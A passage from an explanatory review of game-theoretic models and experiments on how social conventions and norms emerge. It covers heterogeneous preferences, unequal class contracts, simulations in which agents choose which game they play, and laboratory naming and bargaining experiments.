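A minority could impose its norm on the majority. In one simulation, 80 per cent of the agents preferred behaviour 1, but only a quarter of them started with it, while 90 per cent of the minority started with behaviour 2. All the agents ended up playing behaviour 2. This follows from the two-group arithmetic: with b at 0.5, the majority keeps its favourite only if more than 25 per cent of the population play it, and only 22 per cent did at the start. Average payoffs still rose from the initial mixture, because agents gained more from matching than the majority lost by giving up its favourite.

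When agents interacted only with others one or two steps away, patches with different norms formed, with sharp borders between them. When agents gained more from their preferred behaviour than from matching others, they did what they liked. In that case, punishment could create a common norm, and it worked better when agents punished behaviour different from their own than when they punished behaviour they privately disliked. This is probably because agents who have given in to a norm they dislike help to sustain it by hypocritically enforcing it on others, whereas agents who punish according to their tastes go on opposing it.

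Patches may also reflect real differences between places. *The Emergence of Local Norms in Networks* (Burke, Fournier and Prasad, 2006) models doctors who choose between drugs, which suit older patients better, and surgery, which suits younger ones. The doctors are also more likely to choose treatments that neighbouring doctors have recently chosen. If two adjoining regions differ in how many older patients they have, each tends to settle on one treatment for nearly everybody. A young patient in the region with more older patients then gets drugs, while an identical patient in the other region gets surgery. The same mechanism could explain why landlords and tenants divide the crop differently from region to region.

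Without the doctors' errors, a finite network in this model could get stuck in several patterns, but a small error rate usually produced norms that followed the regional averages. *The coexistence of conventions* (1995) reached a related conclusion for games that vary with their location in a "social space". Two conventions can coexist in different regions if the space is uneven in certain ways.

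### When everyone's tastes differ

People rarely fall into two neat groups, so suppose that each villager in the A/B game has a permanent private liking for digging or for tending the plot. Some like tending the plot enough to do it when everybody else digs, and some like digging enough to do it alone. *Fuzzy Conventions* (Pęski 2021) calls an equilibrium in such a population "fuzzy" because some people play A and others play B.

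Let P(x) be the share of people for whom B is the better choice when a share x of their contacts play it. If everyone meets everyone, the equilibria are close to the fixed points, where P(x) = x. If the villagers' preferences have the same distribution as the random shocks behind the logit rule with λ = 1, this equation is the same as the logit village's. There are again two stable outcomes, with about 2 per cent and about 92 per cent playing B. But the 2 per cent are now the same people every day. They play B because it is the better choice for them, not by mistake, so they will not switch over time.

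Pęski asks what an observer can predict without knowing the network. In any large network where no single contact carries much weight, and people's total amounts of contact are not too unequal, the share playing B in equilibrium almost certainly lies between the lowest and highest fixed points, here 2 and 92 per cent. A population divided into many separate villages can have any average in between, because each village may settle at a different fixed point. At the other extreme, certain grid-like networks have essentially one possible average, and every large network of the kind described has some equilibrium close to it. Pęski calls this average the random-utility-dominant, or RU-dominant, outcome. It is the x that maximises

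∫₀ˣ (y − P⁻¹(y)) dy

where P⁻¹(y) is the share of B-players that would persuade a fraction y of the population to play B. One can picture people joining B in order, from the keenest to the least keen. When a share y have joined, the next person needs a share P⁻¹(y), and the formula adds up the differences between what is already there and what each person needs. If everyone has the same tastes, they all need 4/7, and the total for the whole population is 1/2 − 4/7, which is negative, so the best x is zero and everybody plays A. The formula therefore reduces to risk dominance when tastes don't vary. With the logit-like tastes, the RU-dominant outcome is the one with about 2 per cent on B.

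A simple ring does not guarantee this outcome, because a wave of digging that travels around it stops at the first villager who always prefers the plot and never reaches those beyond. On a two-dimensional grid, the wave can go around such villagers.

The theorem requires tastes to be independent, so that how much a person likes B is unrelated to how much the neighbours like it. Pęski describes this assumption as appropriate for some applications but not all. It fails for the doctors' regions, because people in the same place face similar conditions, and for friendships between people who like the same things.

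Tastes may also vary over a range of actions, such as how many hours to work. *On the Emergence of Social Norms* (Cartwright, 2007) assumes that people lose by departing from their ideal action and gain by conforming, and that they gain more when more people conform. Under certain conditions on these gains, if a share ρ of the population conforms to a norm, everyone whose ideal lies within a relative distance ρ of it will conform in the next round. For example, if 30 per cent conform and 45 per cent have ideals within a relative distance of 0.3, at least 45 per cent will conform in the next round. Conformity can keep growing if enough people's ideals are close to the norm, and whether it does so does not depend on whether conforming makes people better off.

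### Different rules, same norm

People may also differ in how they choose. One villager might follow the logit rule, another choose best responses with occasional random errors, and a third switch between the two. *Conventions under Heterogeneous Behavioural Rules* (Newton, 2021) proves that such mixtures need not affect which convention is stochastically stable.

The argument compares each situation with its mirror image, in which A and B are swapped. In the A/B game, an A-player with a share x of partners on B loses 4 − 7x by switching to B. A B-player with the same share x of partners on A loses 3 − 7x by switching to A. A player therefore always loses 1 less by leaving B than by leaving A in the mirror-image situation, so leaving B is at least as likely as leaving A under any rule that makes switches less likely when they lose more payoff. Such a rule is asymmetric towards A. Pęski had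 proved in 2010 that if the whole process is asymmetric towards A, then all-A is stochastically stable.

Newton showed that the property can be checked one person at a time, because if each person's rule is asymmetric towards A, so is the whole process. This remains true if people alternate between asymmetric rules, all follow different ones, or in some cases revise at the same moment as others. The working paper, *Conventions under Heterogeneous Choice Rules* (2019), gives sufficient conditions for several kinds of rule.

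| Rule | What A must satisfy | Does it hold in the A/B game? |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the chooser's own loss from switching | Risk-dominant | Yes |
| Also gives weight to partners' losses | Risk-dominant, and on average the better choice for the partner too | Yes |
| Depends on whether the chooser's current payoff is low | Payoff-dominant and maximin | No |

The middle row covers villagers who care about their neighbours. A partner who is equally likely to play either action gets 8 on average if the villager digs and 1.5 if the villager doesn't, so these villagers also favour A. The last row covers people who experiment when they are doing badly. The maximin action in the A/B game is B, so the theorem gives no guarantee once some villagers behave this way. It also doesn't cover a village where some people are so cautious that B is risk-dominant for them.

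Both exceptions arise because the theorem requires every rule in the mixture to favour the same convention. A norm can therefore survive when people choose in different ways, but the theorem doesn't extend to people who want different norms. In the 60/40 population, X is risk-dominant for one group and Y for the other, and the outcome depends on the sizes of the groups and of the bonus.

### Unequal conventions between classes

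Sometimes the groups have different roles and each interacts only with the other. In *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017), a rich class and a poor class must agree on a contract or get nothing. Suppose an unequal contract pays a landlord 4 and a tenant 1, while an equal one pays each of them 3. Both contracts are conventions, because nobody gains by being the only one to insist on the other contract. The equal contract has the larger total payoff and is risk-dominant, which in this game means that the product of its payoffs is larger (9 against 4).

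With 100 landlords and 300 tenants, roughly the following numbers must deviate together to upset each convention.

| Who deviates | To upset the unequal contract | To upset the equal contract |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords | 25 | 75 |
| Tenants | 171 | 129 |

If deviations are accidents, the unequal contract ends most easily when 25 landlords offer equal terms by mistake, because tenants then do better by insisting on those terms. Ending the equal contract takes at least 75 deviations, so the equal contract prevails in the long run. Hwang and colleagues consider this historically implausible because it implies that unequal customs end through the mistakes of the people who benefit from them.

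They assume instead that deviations are at least partly intentional, so that people mostly deviate towards the contract that favours their own class. If they always do, only tenants challenge the unequal contract and only landlords challenge the equal one. Ending the unequal contract then takes 171 tenants, while restoring it takes 75 landlords, so the unequal contract is stochastically stable even though it is less productive. With these payoffs, it is stable whenever tenants outnumber landlords by more than about 1.3 to 1.

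Being in a large group is a disadvantage here because each tenant decides independently. The share of a large group protesting at any one time rarely strays far from its average, while a small group can more easily reach a high share by chance. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real protests are likely to be correlated. A union or a village meeting that got tenants to refuse together could remove the disadvantage, so the result is best read as describing inequality among people who cannot organise.

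This seems to contradict Neary's finding that a larger group never does worse, but the two models differ in who meets whom. In the Language Game people also meet members of their own group, so a larger group gives each member more partners who share their favourite. Tenants in the contract game never play against other tenants. Hwang and colleagues find that unequal conventions can also last in networks, if most of the poor deal locally while the rich have wider contacts.

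Groups can also fail to reach a common convention because each rules out some actions. In an example from *Coordination and Culture* (Carvalho, 2010), two friends could meet at a bar, a café or a church, but one never enters churches and the other never enters bars, so they can only meet at the café. Suppose meeting is worth 1, and each friend values their own favourite place 0.6 more than the café. Both would gain 0.4 by meeting at the café instead of staying apart. But a friend who thinks the other equally likely to turn up or not expects only 0.5 from the chance of meeting, which is less than the 0.6 lost by giving up their favourite place, so staying apart is risk-dominant. Carvalho proves that for some distributions of tastes, permanent failure to coordinate is the only stochastically stable outcome. A strict taboo can still benefit those who hold it, because anyone who wants to deal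 with them has to choose an action the taboo allows.

### Fixed contacts and chosen ones

The assumptions about contact matter as much as those about tastes. Morris's limit on contagion requires mutual links, so it doesn't apply when thousands of people copy a celebrity who copies none of them. Pęski's results also exclude anyone with that much influence. Newton's theorem allows any fixed pattern of contacts, including one-way influence, but it describes only the limit of very rare errors and doesn't establish how long a population takes to reach the selected convention.

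All of these models also hold the pattern of contacts fixed while behaviour changes. Weidenholzer reviews models without this restriction. In the village where joint digging has a payoff of 8, B spreads round the ring because diggers next to a B-player have to switch. If they can move away and find other diggers instead, the payoff-dominant convention prevails. If space is limited and some people can't move, both conventions may survive in different places.

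Other models let people choose their partners directly but deduct an amount from their payoffs for each link. When the deduction is small, the risk-dominant convention still prevails. When it is large, only the payoff-dominant convention prevails in two of the three models that Weidenholzer describes, and either convention may prevail in the third.

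## Simulated populations that choose which game they play

The models so far fix the payoff table and let people decide only what to do. But people can also differ over what kind of situation they are in. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of farmers who share an irrigation system. Where trust is low, maintenance is a dilemma in which each farmer would rather leave the work to the others, and somebody has to monitor them. Maintaining the same system is a coordination game if everyone expects the neighbours to turn up. Similarly, two states can treat a disputed border as indivisible, so that one's gain is the other's loss, or link it to other issues and look for a trade.

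Mengesha and colleagues treat norms as "population-level attractors in the space of possible games". In their simulation, payoff tables spread through the population, and the norm is the table that most agents end up with. They wanted to explain why people in poor societies keep believing that one person's gain must be another's loss, even though this zero-sum belief discourages cooperation and investment.

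### A map of games

A symmetric game with two actions has four payoffs. Both players get R if both take the first action and P if both take the second. If they differ, the one who took the first action gets S and the other gets T. Subtracting P from all four and dividing by R − P turns R into 1 and P into 0, which leaves two numbers:

U = (S − P) / (R − P)

V = (T − P) / (R − P)

In the A/B game, R is 10, S is 0, T is 6 and P is 3, so U is −3/7 and V is 3/7. The game is therefore at the point (−0.43, 0.43), and doubling every payoff or adding 5 to each does not move it. The first action in a coordination game is risk-dominant when 1 + U is greater than V. Here 1 + U is 0.57 and V is 0.43, so the first action is risk-dominant. If the reward for joint digging falls from 10 to 8, the point moves to (−0.6, 0.6) and the second action becomes risk-dominant.

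The map runs from −1 to 2 in both directions. Mengesha and colleagues also subtract each game's average payoff from its four entries, so that no game spreads merely because all its payoffs are high. This makes the A/B game's entries R = 0.75, S = −0.68, T = 0.18 and P = −0.25.

In deadlock, each player would rather that both defected than that both cooperated, so P is greater than R, but on the map R is always greater. To place deadlock on the map, Mengesha and Roy (2025) swap the names of the actions in *Evolutionary Game Selection Leads to Emergent Inequality*, the earlier version of the model, so that defection becomes the first action. Suppose two neighbours each get 3 if both tend their own plots and 2 if both dig. If only one tends, that neighbour gets 4 and the one who digs gets 1. With tending as the first action, the game is at (2, −1) on the map.

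Mengesha and colleagues also give each game a zero-sumness index Z, based on the correlation between the two players' payoffs. Z is 1 if one player's gain is always the other's loss and −1 if their interests coincide. The values in the table assume that Z is the ordinary correlation over the four outcomes with its sign reversed.

| Game | Position on the map | Example (U, V) | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
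| Pure coordination | U and V below 0 | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| Stag hunt | U below 0, V from 0 to 1 | A/B game | −0.34 |
| Harmony | U and V from 0 to 1, U larger | (0.8, 0.4) | −0.73 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | U below 0, V above 1 | (−1, 2) | 0.8 |
| Deadlock | U above 1, V below 0 | (2, −1) | 0.8 |

No game on the map reaches 1, because both players prefer R to P. Even in the prisoner's dilemma at (−1, 2), both players do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection. "Zero-sum norm" is therefore a loose name for a game in which the players' interests mostly conflict.

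### How agents value and play a game

The agents do not respond to the payoffs directly. In one version they are risk-averse and value a payoff c at

−e^(−ηc) + ηc + 1

which economists call a linex function. With η at 1, losing 1 counts about 1.7 times as much as gaining 1. This is enough to make tending the plot the risk-dominant action in the A/B game, and so is any η above about 0.6. In the other version the agents follow prospect theory, with a reference point, loss aversion ω, and curves for gains and losses that both depend on η.

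The linex function complicates any comparison between caution and rationality. Its slope is always greater than η, so raising η to make agents more cautious also widens the differences between payoffs. Like raising λ, this makes their choices more precise, unless λ is lowered to compensate.

For each game, the method finds the logit equilibrium for every combination of λ and η and averages the results over the population. The average, S(g), is how often people who think they are playing game g choose the first action. In the prisoner's dilemma at (−1, 2), cooperating lowers a risk-neutral player's payoff by 1 whatever the partner does. Someone with a precision λ of 1 cooperates 27 per cent of the time and someone with a λ of 3 about 5 per cent, so a population split equally between the two has an S(g) of 16 per cent. If everyone had a λ of 2, S(g) would be 12 per cent.

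A coordination game can have two stable outcomes, but S(g) is a single number. The choice between conventions, the problem studied in earlier sections, must therefore be settled before the method can compare games.

### Success within a game and across games

The fitness of a game is the average material payoff to someone who plays it, when partners are equally likely to be playing any game on the map. A partner's game matters only through how often it leads them to take the first action. If m is the average of S(g) over the whole map, the fitness of a game is

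Φ(g) = S·m + S·(1 − m)·U + (1 − S)·m·V

less the game's average payoff, where S is short for S(g). The player is in effect always facing the same imaginary partner, who takes the first action with probability m.

m would be about 0.75 if players were perfectly precise and took the risk-dominant action wherever there are two conventions. The table uses this value to compare how each game does among its own players and against the average partner.

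| Game | Payoff if everyone plays it | Payoff against the average partner |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination (−1, −1) | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Stag hunt (A/B game) | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Harmony (0.8, 0.4) | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Deadlock (2, −1) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (−1, 2) | −0.50 | 1.00 |

Agents do best when both play pure coordination and worst when both play the prisoner's dilemma, but against the average partner an agent does best playing the prisoner's dilemma. A coordination player needs its partner to take the same action, and loses heavily when the partner is playing another game and acts differently. A prisoner's dilemma player can defect, which is its best action whatever the partner does and earns the most when the partner cooperates. Harmony players lose little because they also have an action that is best whatever the partner does, and they need less from their partners.

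Mengesha and colleagues describe this as a pressure towards maximin play. *Smart Transformations* (2015) gives some reason to doubt that maximin is the best form of caution. Its players have no idea what their partner will do. In simulations of 5,000 random symmetric games with two actions, players who minimised their largest possible regret earned more than those who maximised their worst payoff. Regret is the difference between a player's payoff and what the best reply would have earned. In the A/B game, the largest possible regret is 3 for digging and 4 for tending the plot, so a regret minimiser digs, whereas a maximin player doesn't. A proof in the paper extends the result beyond the games sampled. However, the players share a payoff table, so the result doesn't directly cover partners who are playing different games.

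### Which games attract

From any point on the map, the population moves in the direction that raises fitness fastest, and the attractors are the local peaks. Mengesha and colleagues report that risk-neutral agents settle on pure coordination games, while agents with the linex function end up at the prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. Under prospect theory, agents again settle on coordination games in which both players do best by cooperating.

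The attractor also moves as the population's average traits change. When λ and η are both low, play is mostly noise and the attractor lies near the middle of the map. As λ rises, the attractor moves to coordination games and then through the stag hunt to harmony. If η also rises, it jumps to deadlock, where the two utility functions give the same result. At still higher η, it returns to harmony. The effect of caution therefore depends on how precise people are, and loss aversion doesn't protect a very precise and cautious population from deadlock.

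The reported attractor for risk-neutral agents is hard to reproduce from the fitness formula. At the pure coordination corner, raising U improves fitness unless m is above 0.75, and it moves the population away from coordination towards deadlock. For perfectly precise players, m is almost exactly 0.75, and errors would probably lower it, so small details of the calculation could determine the result. The position of the prisoner's dilemma attractor may also depend on where the map ends, because with m at 0.75 its fitness keeps rising as V increases past 2.

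In Nax and Newton's theorems on risk attitudes, risk aversion and the usual form of loss aversion both favour the maximin convention, whereas in the game-choice model loss aversion undoes the effect of risk aversion. These results don't contradict each other, since the theorems compare two conventions within a fixed game. Loss aversion also may not be responsible for the difference, because the prospect-theory agents have a different function, with a reference point and an S-shaped curve, rather than the linex function with loss aversion added.

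That curve is also extreme. The simulation draws η from a log-normal distribution with a median of about 4, which gives exponents of 0.2 for gains and 0.33 for losses. Even an η of 1.4 gives 0.42 and 0.59, whereas Tversky and Kahneman estimated 0.88 for both. Nax and Newton's example of a loss-dominant convention that fails under prospect theory needed an exponent below about 0.67, so these agents fall well within the range where such reversals occur. Isolating the effect of loss aversion would require a comparison that changes only ω.

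Linex utility does not always preserve risk dominance, although Mengesha and colleagues also state that it does. It preserves the order of the four payoffs, but risk dominance depends on the distances between them, and in the A/B game the risk-dominant equilibrium switches. Both of their utility functions are increasing, so they preserve payoff order and cannot remove a dominant action. This is a problem for their claim that agents in deadlock or the prisoner's dilemma perceive themselves to be in coordination or stag-hunt games. If the claim were right, it would also weaken the link to zero-sum beliefs, because people living under a zero-sum norm would not see it as zero-sum.

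### Could one person gain by leaving?

Mengesha and colleagues compare their attractors to Nash equilibria, in which each player responds to what the others actually do. The fitness formula instead averages over every game on the map, including games nobody plays any more, so the imaginary partner stays the same after the whole population has settled on one game.

To test the analogy, suppose everyone plays the same game and one person adopts a different one. The players are perfectly precise, and each player's payoffs come from their own table.

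| Everyone plays | Payoff to each | A better game for one person | That person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination (−1, −1) | 1.25 | Prisoner's dilemma | 1.50 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (−1, 2) | −0.50 | Deadlock | 1.50 |
| Deadlock (2, −1) | 0.50 | Prisoner's dilemma | 1.50 |

None of the three is stable against unilateral deviation. The prisoner's dilemma corner fails even against a tiny change. If everyone defects, nobody ever receives V, so a player who lowers V from 2 to 1.9 loses no payoff and reduces the average that the method subtracts. Against the imaginary partner, who often cooperates, the same change leaves the player worse off. Pure coordination withstands small changes, which all make a player worse off, but a player can gain by jumping to a distant game.

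On these assumptions, the equilibrium is a mixture in which two thirds of the population play deadlock and one third play the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone gets a payoff of about 0.83, and nobody could get a higher payoff by switching to another game on the map. Both are games of conflict, so the exercise supports the idea that conflict can persist in such a population, but it doesn't support treating each peak in the landscape as a norm.

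The simulation is closer to a real test because its agents meet partners who play the games currently in use. There are 200 agents, each with a fixed λ, η and ω and an initial game of their own. In each of 200 periods, an agent:

1. draws a partner from among its contacts;
2. chooses an action by the logit rule and receives a payoff from its own table;
3. compares utilities with the partner and may move its own game towards the partner's;
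4. may drop or add contacts, with a preference for people of similar recent income.

Each agent's reference point is its average payoff over the last five periods. Agents only play during the first five periods, to limit the effect of early luck. Mengesha and colleagues repeated the simulation ten times and report that the attractors from the formula remained stable, though with more spread and more dependence on history.

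That is evidence that the attractors survive imitation. It is weaker evidence that they survive deviation, since agents who copy one another can only reach games between those already present. New games come from rare mutations, whose rate is inversely proportional to the square of the population size. If the rate is exactly 1/200² for each agent in each period, a whole run contains about one mutation. The replicator dynamic has the same limitation. A direct test would start a population at an attractor, give a few agents a different game and see whether that game spreads.

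The copying rule also differs from the fitness formula, which averages material payoffs over many partners. The simulated agents instead compare subjective utilities after a single meeting. When an agent playing pure coordination meets a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, the coordination player gets −1 and the defector gets 2, before any adjustment for the average. The coordination player will almost certainly want to copy the defector's game, even though two defectors who meet get nothing.

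Giving each person their own payoff table is also odd. When a farmer who expects everyone to help meets one who expects everyone to shirk, their payoffs for the same encounter come from different games. A norm would usually change the game for both of them.

### Precision, income and inequality

In the simulation, average income rises with precision up to a λ of about 2.5 and then declines or levels off. Mengesha and colleagues attribute this to brittleness, because very precise agents choose what is best within their own game and do badly when partners are playing another. More risk-averse populations earn more at low precision and less at high precision. Cooperation also peaks at intermediate precision, but with no risk aversion, while income peaks with substantial risk aversion.

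Individuals nevertheless benefit from being more precise than those around them. The correlation between an agent's precision and its income climbs to about 0.25 in the first 75 periods and then falls to about 0.18, so no agent would have reason to become less precise to raise the average income. Risk aversion has a slightly negative correlation with income, about −0.07. A population whose members differ in λ and η also earns less in total than a uniform one with the same averages.

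Populations with higher incomes were also more unequal. The researchers measured welfare with Amartya Sen's formula, average income multiplied by 1 − G. G is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone earns the same and approaches 1 if one person earns everything. The results fell into three clusters. In the first, precise agents earned high but unequal incomes, while in the second, imprecise agents earned less but more equally. In the third, welfare was about the same as in the first, although zero-sum norms prevailed.

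Their explanation, that precise agents exploit less precise partners, fits the correlations. But according to the caption of the appendix's cluster comparison, higher rationality increases equality and reduces income, which is the opposite pattern. The direction of the trade-off is therefore uncertain.

### The effect of normalisation

Mengesha and colleagues ran 3,584 combinations of five settings, three times each, to find out which settings mattered most. They used Sobol indices, which divide the variation in an outcome among the settings. A setting's total index is the share of the variation that involves that setting, alone or in combination with others.

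| Setting | Income | Inequality | Zero-sumness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of payoffs | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Loss aversion (ω) | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Risk aversion (η) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Preference for contacts with similar income | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Precision (λ) | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

Normalisation, the modeller's choice of how to rescale the payoff tables, accounts for nearly all the variation in income. This is partly trivial, since rescaling payoffs changes the units in which agents earn. But normalisation alone also explains 41 per cent of the variation in how zero-sum a game is, which does not depend on units, while each other setting alone explains 3 per cent or less. Risk aversion, loss aversion and precision affect which norm emerges, but almost entirely in combination with other settings.

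The peak in income at intermediate precision may be real within the model, but with a total index of 0.03, the effect is small across the range of settings the researchers tried. None of the indices shows whether real payoffs should be rescaled at all.

Mengesha and Roy had already found that normalisation changes the outcome. Without it, their agents all moved to the corner of the map where U and V are highest, because payoffs are largest there, and the Gini coefficient was 0.12. With it, several games attracted agents and the coefficient was 0.41. They interpret the first case as a society in which new technology raises everyone's productivity, and the second as one in which people can prosper only by coordinating better. On that reading, normalisation assumes that growth has stopped, so the zero-sum results apply only to societies where it has. In the same model, risk aversion slowed the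 spread of successful games, which spread fastest when precision was high but not maximal.

### When both players share the game

A different model avoids private payoff tables by letting one player change the game for both. Frey and Atkisson (2020), in *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes*, also argue that people who follow a norm experience different payoffs as well as behaving differently. They map the 144 games in which two players each have two actions and rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4. Two games are neighbours if swapping two adjacent ranks of one player turns one into the other.

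In the prisoner's dilemma, a player ranks exploiting the partner at 4, the best outcome, and mutual cooperation at 3. Swapping these ranks for both players produces a stag hunt. Swapping ranks 1 and 2 as well removes the dilemma, because cooperation is then best whatever the partner does.

Whoever earns more in the first game chooses every later move. This player doesn't care about the other and wants a game with exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. That equilibrium must also be the chooser's favourite outcome. Of the 144 games, 54 meet this description, and the process stops when it reaches one of them. Half of the 54 are win–win games, in which both players have the same favourite outcome, compared with a quarter of all 144.

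The other player is equally likely to rank the chooser's favourite outcome first, second, third or last. That outcome is an equilibrium only if the other player can't do better by switching. The chance of this is 1 if they rank it first, 2/3 if second, 1/3 if third and 0 if last, which averages to 1/2. Shared favourites therefore double from 1/4 of all games to 1/2 of those where the chooser's favourite is an equilibrium. Ruling out games with a second equilibrium removes the same proportion of games with and without a shared favourite, so the share stays at 1/2. A selfish player thus ends up with fair games quite often, because the other player is less likely to switch away from an outcome that suits them.

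The effect fades quickly in larger groups. With n players there are 2^n outcomes, and each additional player has a one in 2^n chance of sharing the first player's favourite. So a quarter of games are win-win with two players, one in 64 with three, and about one in a billion with six. The agents make no errors and have no risk attitudes, and the stag hunt isn't an attractor because it has two equilibria. The model therefore explains how people might move away from dilemmas, but not how they would choose between conventions.

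Small changes in what the chooser wants have large effects. In a preprint with the same title, Frey and Atkisson (2019) had the chooser break ties between equally good games by looking at the other player's payoff. None of the attractors were win–win when choosers preferred a larger gap between the two payoffs, but all of them were when choosers preferred a larger sum. The copying rule in the simulation of 200 agents compares the payoffs of the two agents who have just met. This rewards doing better than one's partner, so the rule may itself push a population towards games of conflict.

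### When beliefs about the game can be wrong

In these models no game is the true one, but Gavrilets and Seabright (2025), in *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews*, assume that each encounter really is either zero-sum or positive-sum and that people may misjudge it. Competing is the better choice in the share q of encounters that are zero-sum, and cooperating is better in the rest. One type of person always recognises a zero-sum encounter but mistakes a positive-sum one for zero-sum with probability δ. The other type makes the opposite mistake with the same probability.

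Let r₀ be the net gain from competing when that is right, and r₁ the net gain from cooperating when that is right. A mistaken person misses one of these gains and wastes effort worth the other, so each mistake costs r₀ + r₁. The average advantage of the zero-sum type is

s = (r₀ + r₁) × δ × (2q − 1)

which is positive only if most encounters are zero-sum. If people meet at random and worldviews spread according to their payoffs, the more accurate type takes over completely, whatever the starting point. Suppose r₀ and r₁ are both 1, δ is 0.2 and 40 per cent of encounters are zero-sum. Then s is −0.08, and the zero-sum type dies out.

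Inaccurate worldviews can last if people tend to meet others like themselves. Someone who wrongly expects cooperation competes too little, which benefits the partner, and two such people benefit each other. If a fifth of the population always meets its own type, the positive-sum type wins in this example when up to 60 per cent of encounters are zero-sum. *Zero-Sum Environments, the Evolution of Effort-Suppressing Beliefs, and Economic Development* (Bergeron, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) reports a related result for beliefs that discourage effort. In its model, one person's effort partly harms the other. When like meets like, people who moderately underestimate the return to effort avoid wasteful competition and displace those with accurate beliefs.

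Gavrilets and Seabright add a conformity benefit, with strength α, from sharing other people's worldview, which makes the outcome depend on the views people start with. In the example with random meetings and α at 0.2, the zero-sum view still disappears if fewer than 70 per cent start with it, but takes over if more do. A society whose circumstances have improved can therefore keep a worldview that used to be accurate. Conformity is the model's only source of multiple norms among people who meet at random, because the best effort in each encounter doesn't depend on what the partner does.

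A leader or broadcaster may also convert people to the zero-sum view at some rate β. In the same example, the share of people who hold this view rises gradually from zero to 35 per cent as β rises from zero to about 0.049. Above that rate, no mixed state is stable and everyone adopts the zero-sum view. The broadcaster needs less persuasive power if followers mostly meet one another, as the audience of a partisan channel might. Gavrilets and Seabright also show that attracting such an audience can be profitable.

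The two approaches differ over whether persuasion can change a norm. According to Gavrilets and Seabright, it can do so in either direction if it is strong enough to reach the tipping point. Mengesha and colleagues expect it to fail because people persuaded to cooperate would be exploited and would change back. They instead recommend insurance and safety nets to reduce risk aversion. But their agents' risk aversion is a fixed trait that a safer environment cannot lower, so this recommendation rests on an assumption from outside the simulation.

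## Laboratory experiments with people

The agents in these simulations follow the rule the modeller gives them, but real people may behave differently. In a laboratory, experimenters can control who meets whom, what each person sees and how much each outcome pays. They can then compare each choice with the best response, and the group's final state with the one theory predicts.

### Agreeing on a name

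Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, tested whether a group can form a convention without anyone intending to. In each round of their online game, two people saw the same picture of a face and had 20 seconds to type a name for it. Each player earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't, although nobody's balance could fall below zero. The players then saw each other's answers and moved on to another partner. They didn't know how many people were playing, and they earned nothing for agreement across the whole group.

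The main trials had 24, 48 or 96 players. The researchers varied who could meet whom.

| Possible partners | Average share using the most popular name |
|---|---|
| The four nearest people on a ring | 30% |
| Four people chosen at random | 33% |
| Anyone in the group | 96% |

On the ring, neighbours agreed quickly, and in some trials half the pairs matched by the fourth round. But the matching rate never rose above 75 per cent, because different regions settled on different names and people at the borders kept failing to match. In the fully mixed groups, people failed to match more often at first, and then a single name took over. In groups of 24, everyone was using it by about round 22. The group of 96 took roughly as long, although in 40 rounds nobody could have met more than 40 of the other 95 players.

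The winning names don't seem to have had an initial advantage. When players could type anything, they suggested more names than there were players. Results were also much the same when players chose from a shuffled list of ten names.

This result is compatible with Ellison's finding that local contact speeds up convergence, because in Ellison's model one convention is risk-dominant and can spread from a small cluster. In the experiment, no name has that advantage, so the border between two names moves only by chance. The local conventions on the ring may also be temporary. Centola and Baronchelli's simulations suggest that a ring would eventually settle on one name too, but that a ring twice the size would take about four times as long. The experiment, which lasted 25 or 30 rounds on average, was probably too short to show this.

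### Agreeing on a price

Gallo (2020), in *Communication Networks in Markets*, studied a convention for dividing something. Young describes an earlier version of the experiment in detail. Six buyers bargained separately with the same seller, a computer program, for 50 rounds. Buyer and seller each demanded part of 17 tokens, so nobody could propose an exact half or third. As in Sawa's model, both got nothing if their demands added up to more than 17. Before each round, buyers saw a sample of the seller's recent demands from the other buyers they were connected to. The program made a best response to a sample of buyers' demands 95 per cent of the time and chose at random otherwise.

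Young counts a group as having a norm if at least five of the six buyers make the same demand for at least four rounds in a row. Of 13 groups, 11 reached a norm, after 33 rounds on average. The norms gave buyers between 9 and 14 tokens.

Gallo also varied the connections between buyers. In one network, every buyer had four contacts and saw eight demands. In another, shaped like a star, one buyer was connected to all the others, who had no other contacts and saw only two demands each. According to the theory, people with small samples give in more easily. Suppose a buyer has been asking for 10 tokens and the seller for 7, and the buyer then sees a demand for 9. Asking for 8 is now safe. If that demand is one of two in the sample, asking for 10 seems to succeed half the time and is worth 5 on average, so the buyer gives in. If it is one of eight, asking for 10 is worth 8.75, and the buyer holds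 out.

In the last ten rounds, average demands were about 10 per cent higher in the network where everyone had four contacts. This supports the prediction only for buyers, because Gallo programmed the seller to follow the theory's rule. Human sellers might have reacted differently to the same buyers.

### A ring of people with different favourites

Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, tested whether rare errors can decide which norm a divided group adopts. Each of twenty participants had a position on a ring and interacted with the two nearest people on either side. In each of 150 rounds, everyone chose red or blue. They earned 1 unit for every neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus P for choosing their favourite colour. Favourites alternated around the ring, so everyone had two neighbours who shared their favourite and two who didn't.

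With P at 1, the game has three kinds of equilibrium:

- Everyone chooses their own favourite. Each person gets 3 and would get 2 by switching.
- Everyone chooses the same colour. People who like it get 5 and the others get 4. Anyone who switched alone would get 0 or 1.
- The ring divides into red and blue blocks of at least five people. In a red block of three, the person in the middle prefers blue and has two blue neighbours just outside the block, so blue pays 3 and red only 2. In a block of five with red-lovers at both ends, nobody gains by switching.

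If everyone starts with their favourite and always makes the best response, no one switches. Two errors are enough to change this. Suppose the positions are numbered from 1 to 20, with blue-lovers in the even ones, and the people at 20 and 2 both choose red by mistake. Each now has three neighbours on red, so the payoff is 3 for staying with red and 2 for returning to blue. The people at 4 and 18 also have three neighbours on red, and they switch in the next round. Those at 6 and 16 follow, then 8 and 14, then 10 and 12, so everyone is choosing red four rounds after the mistake.

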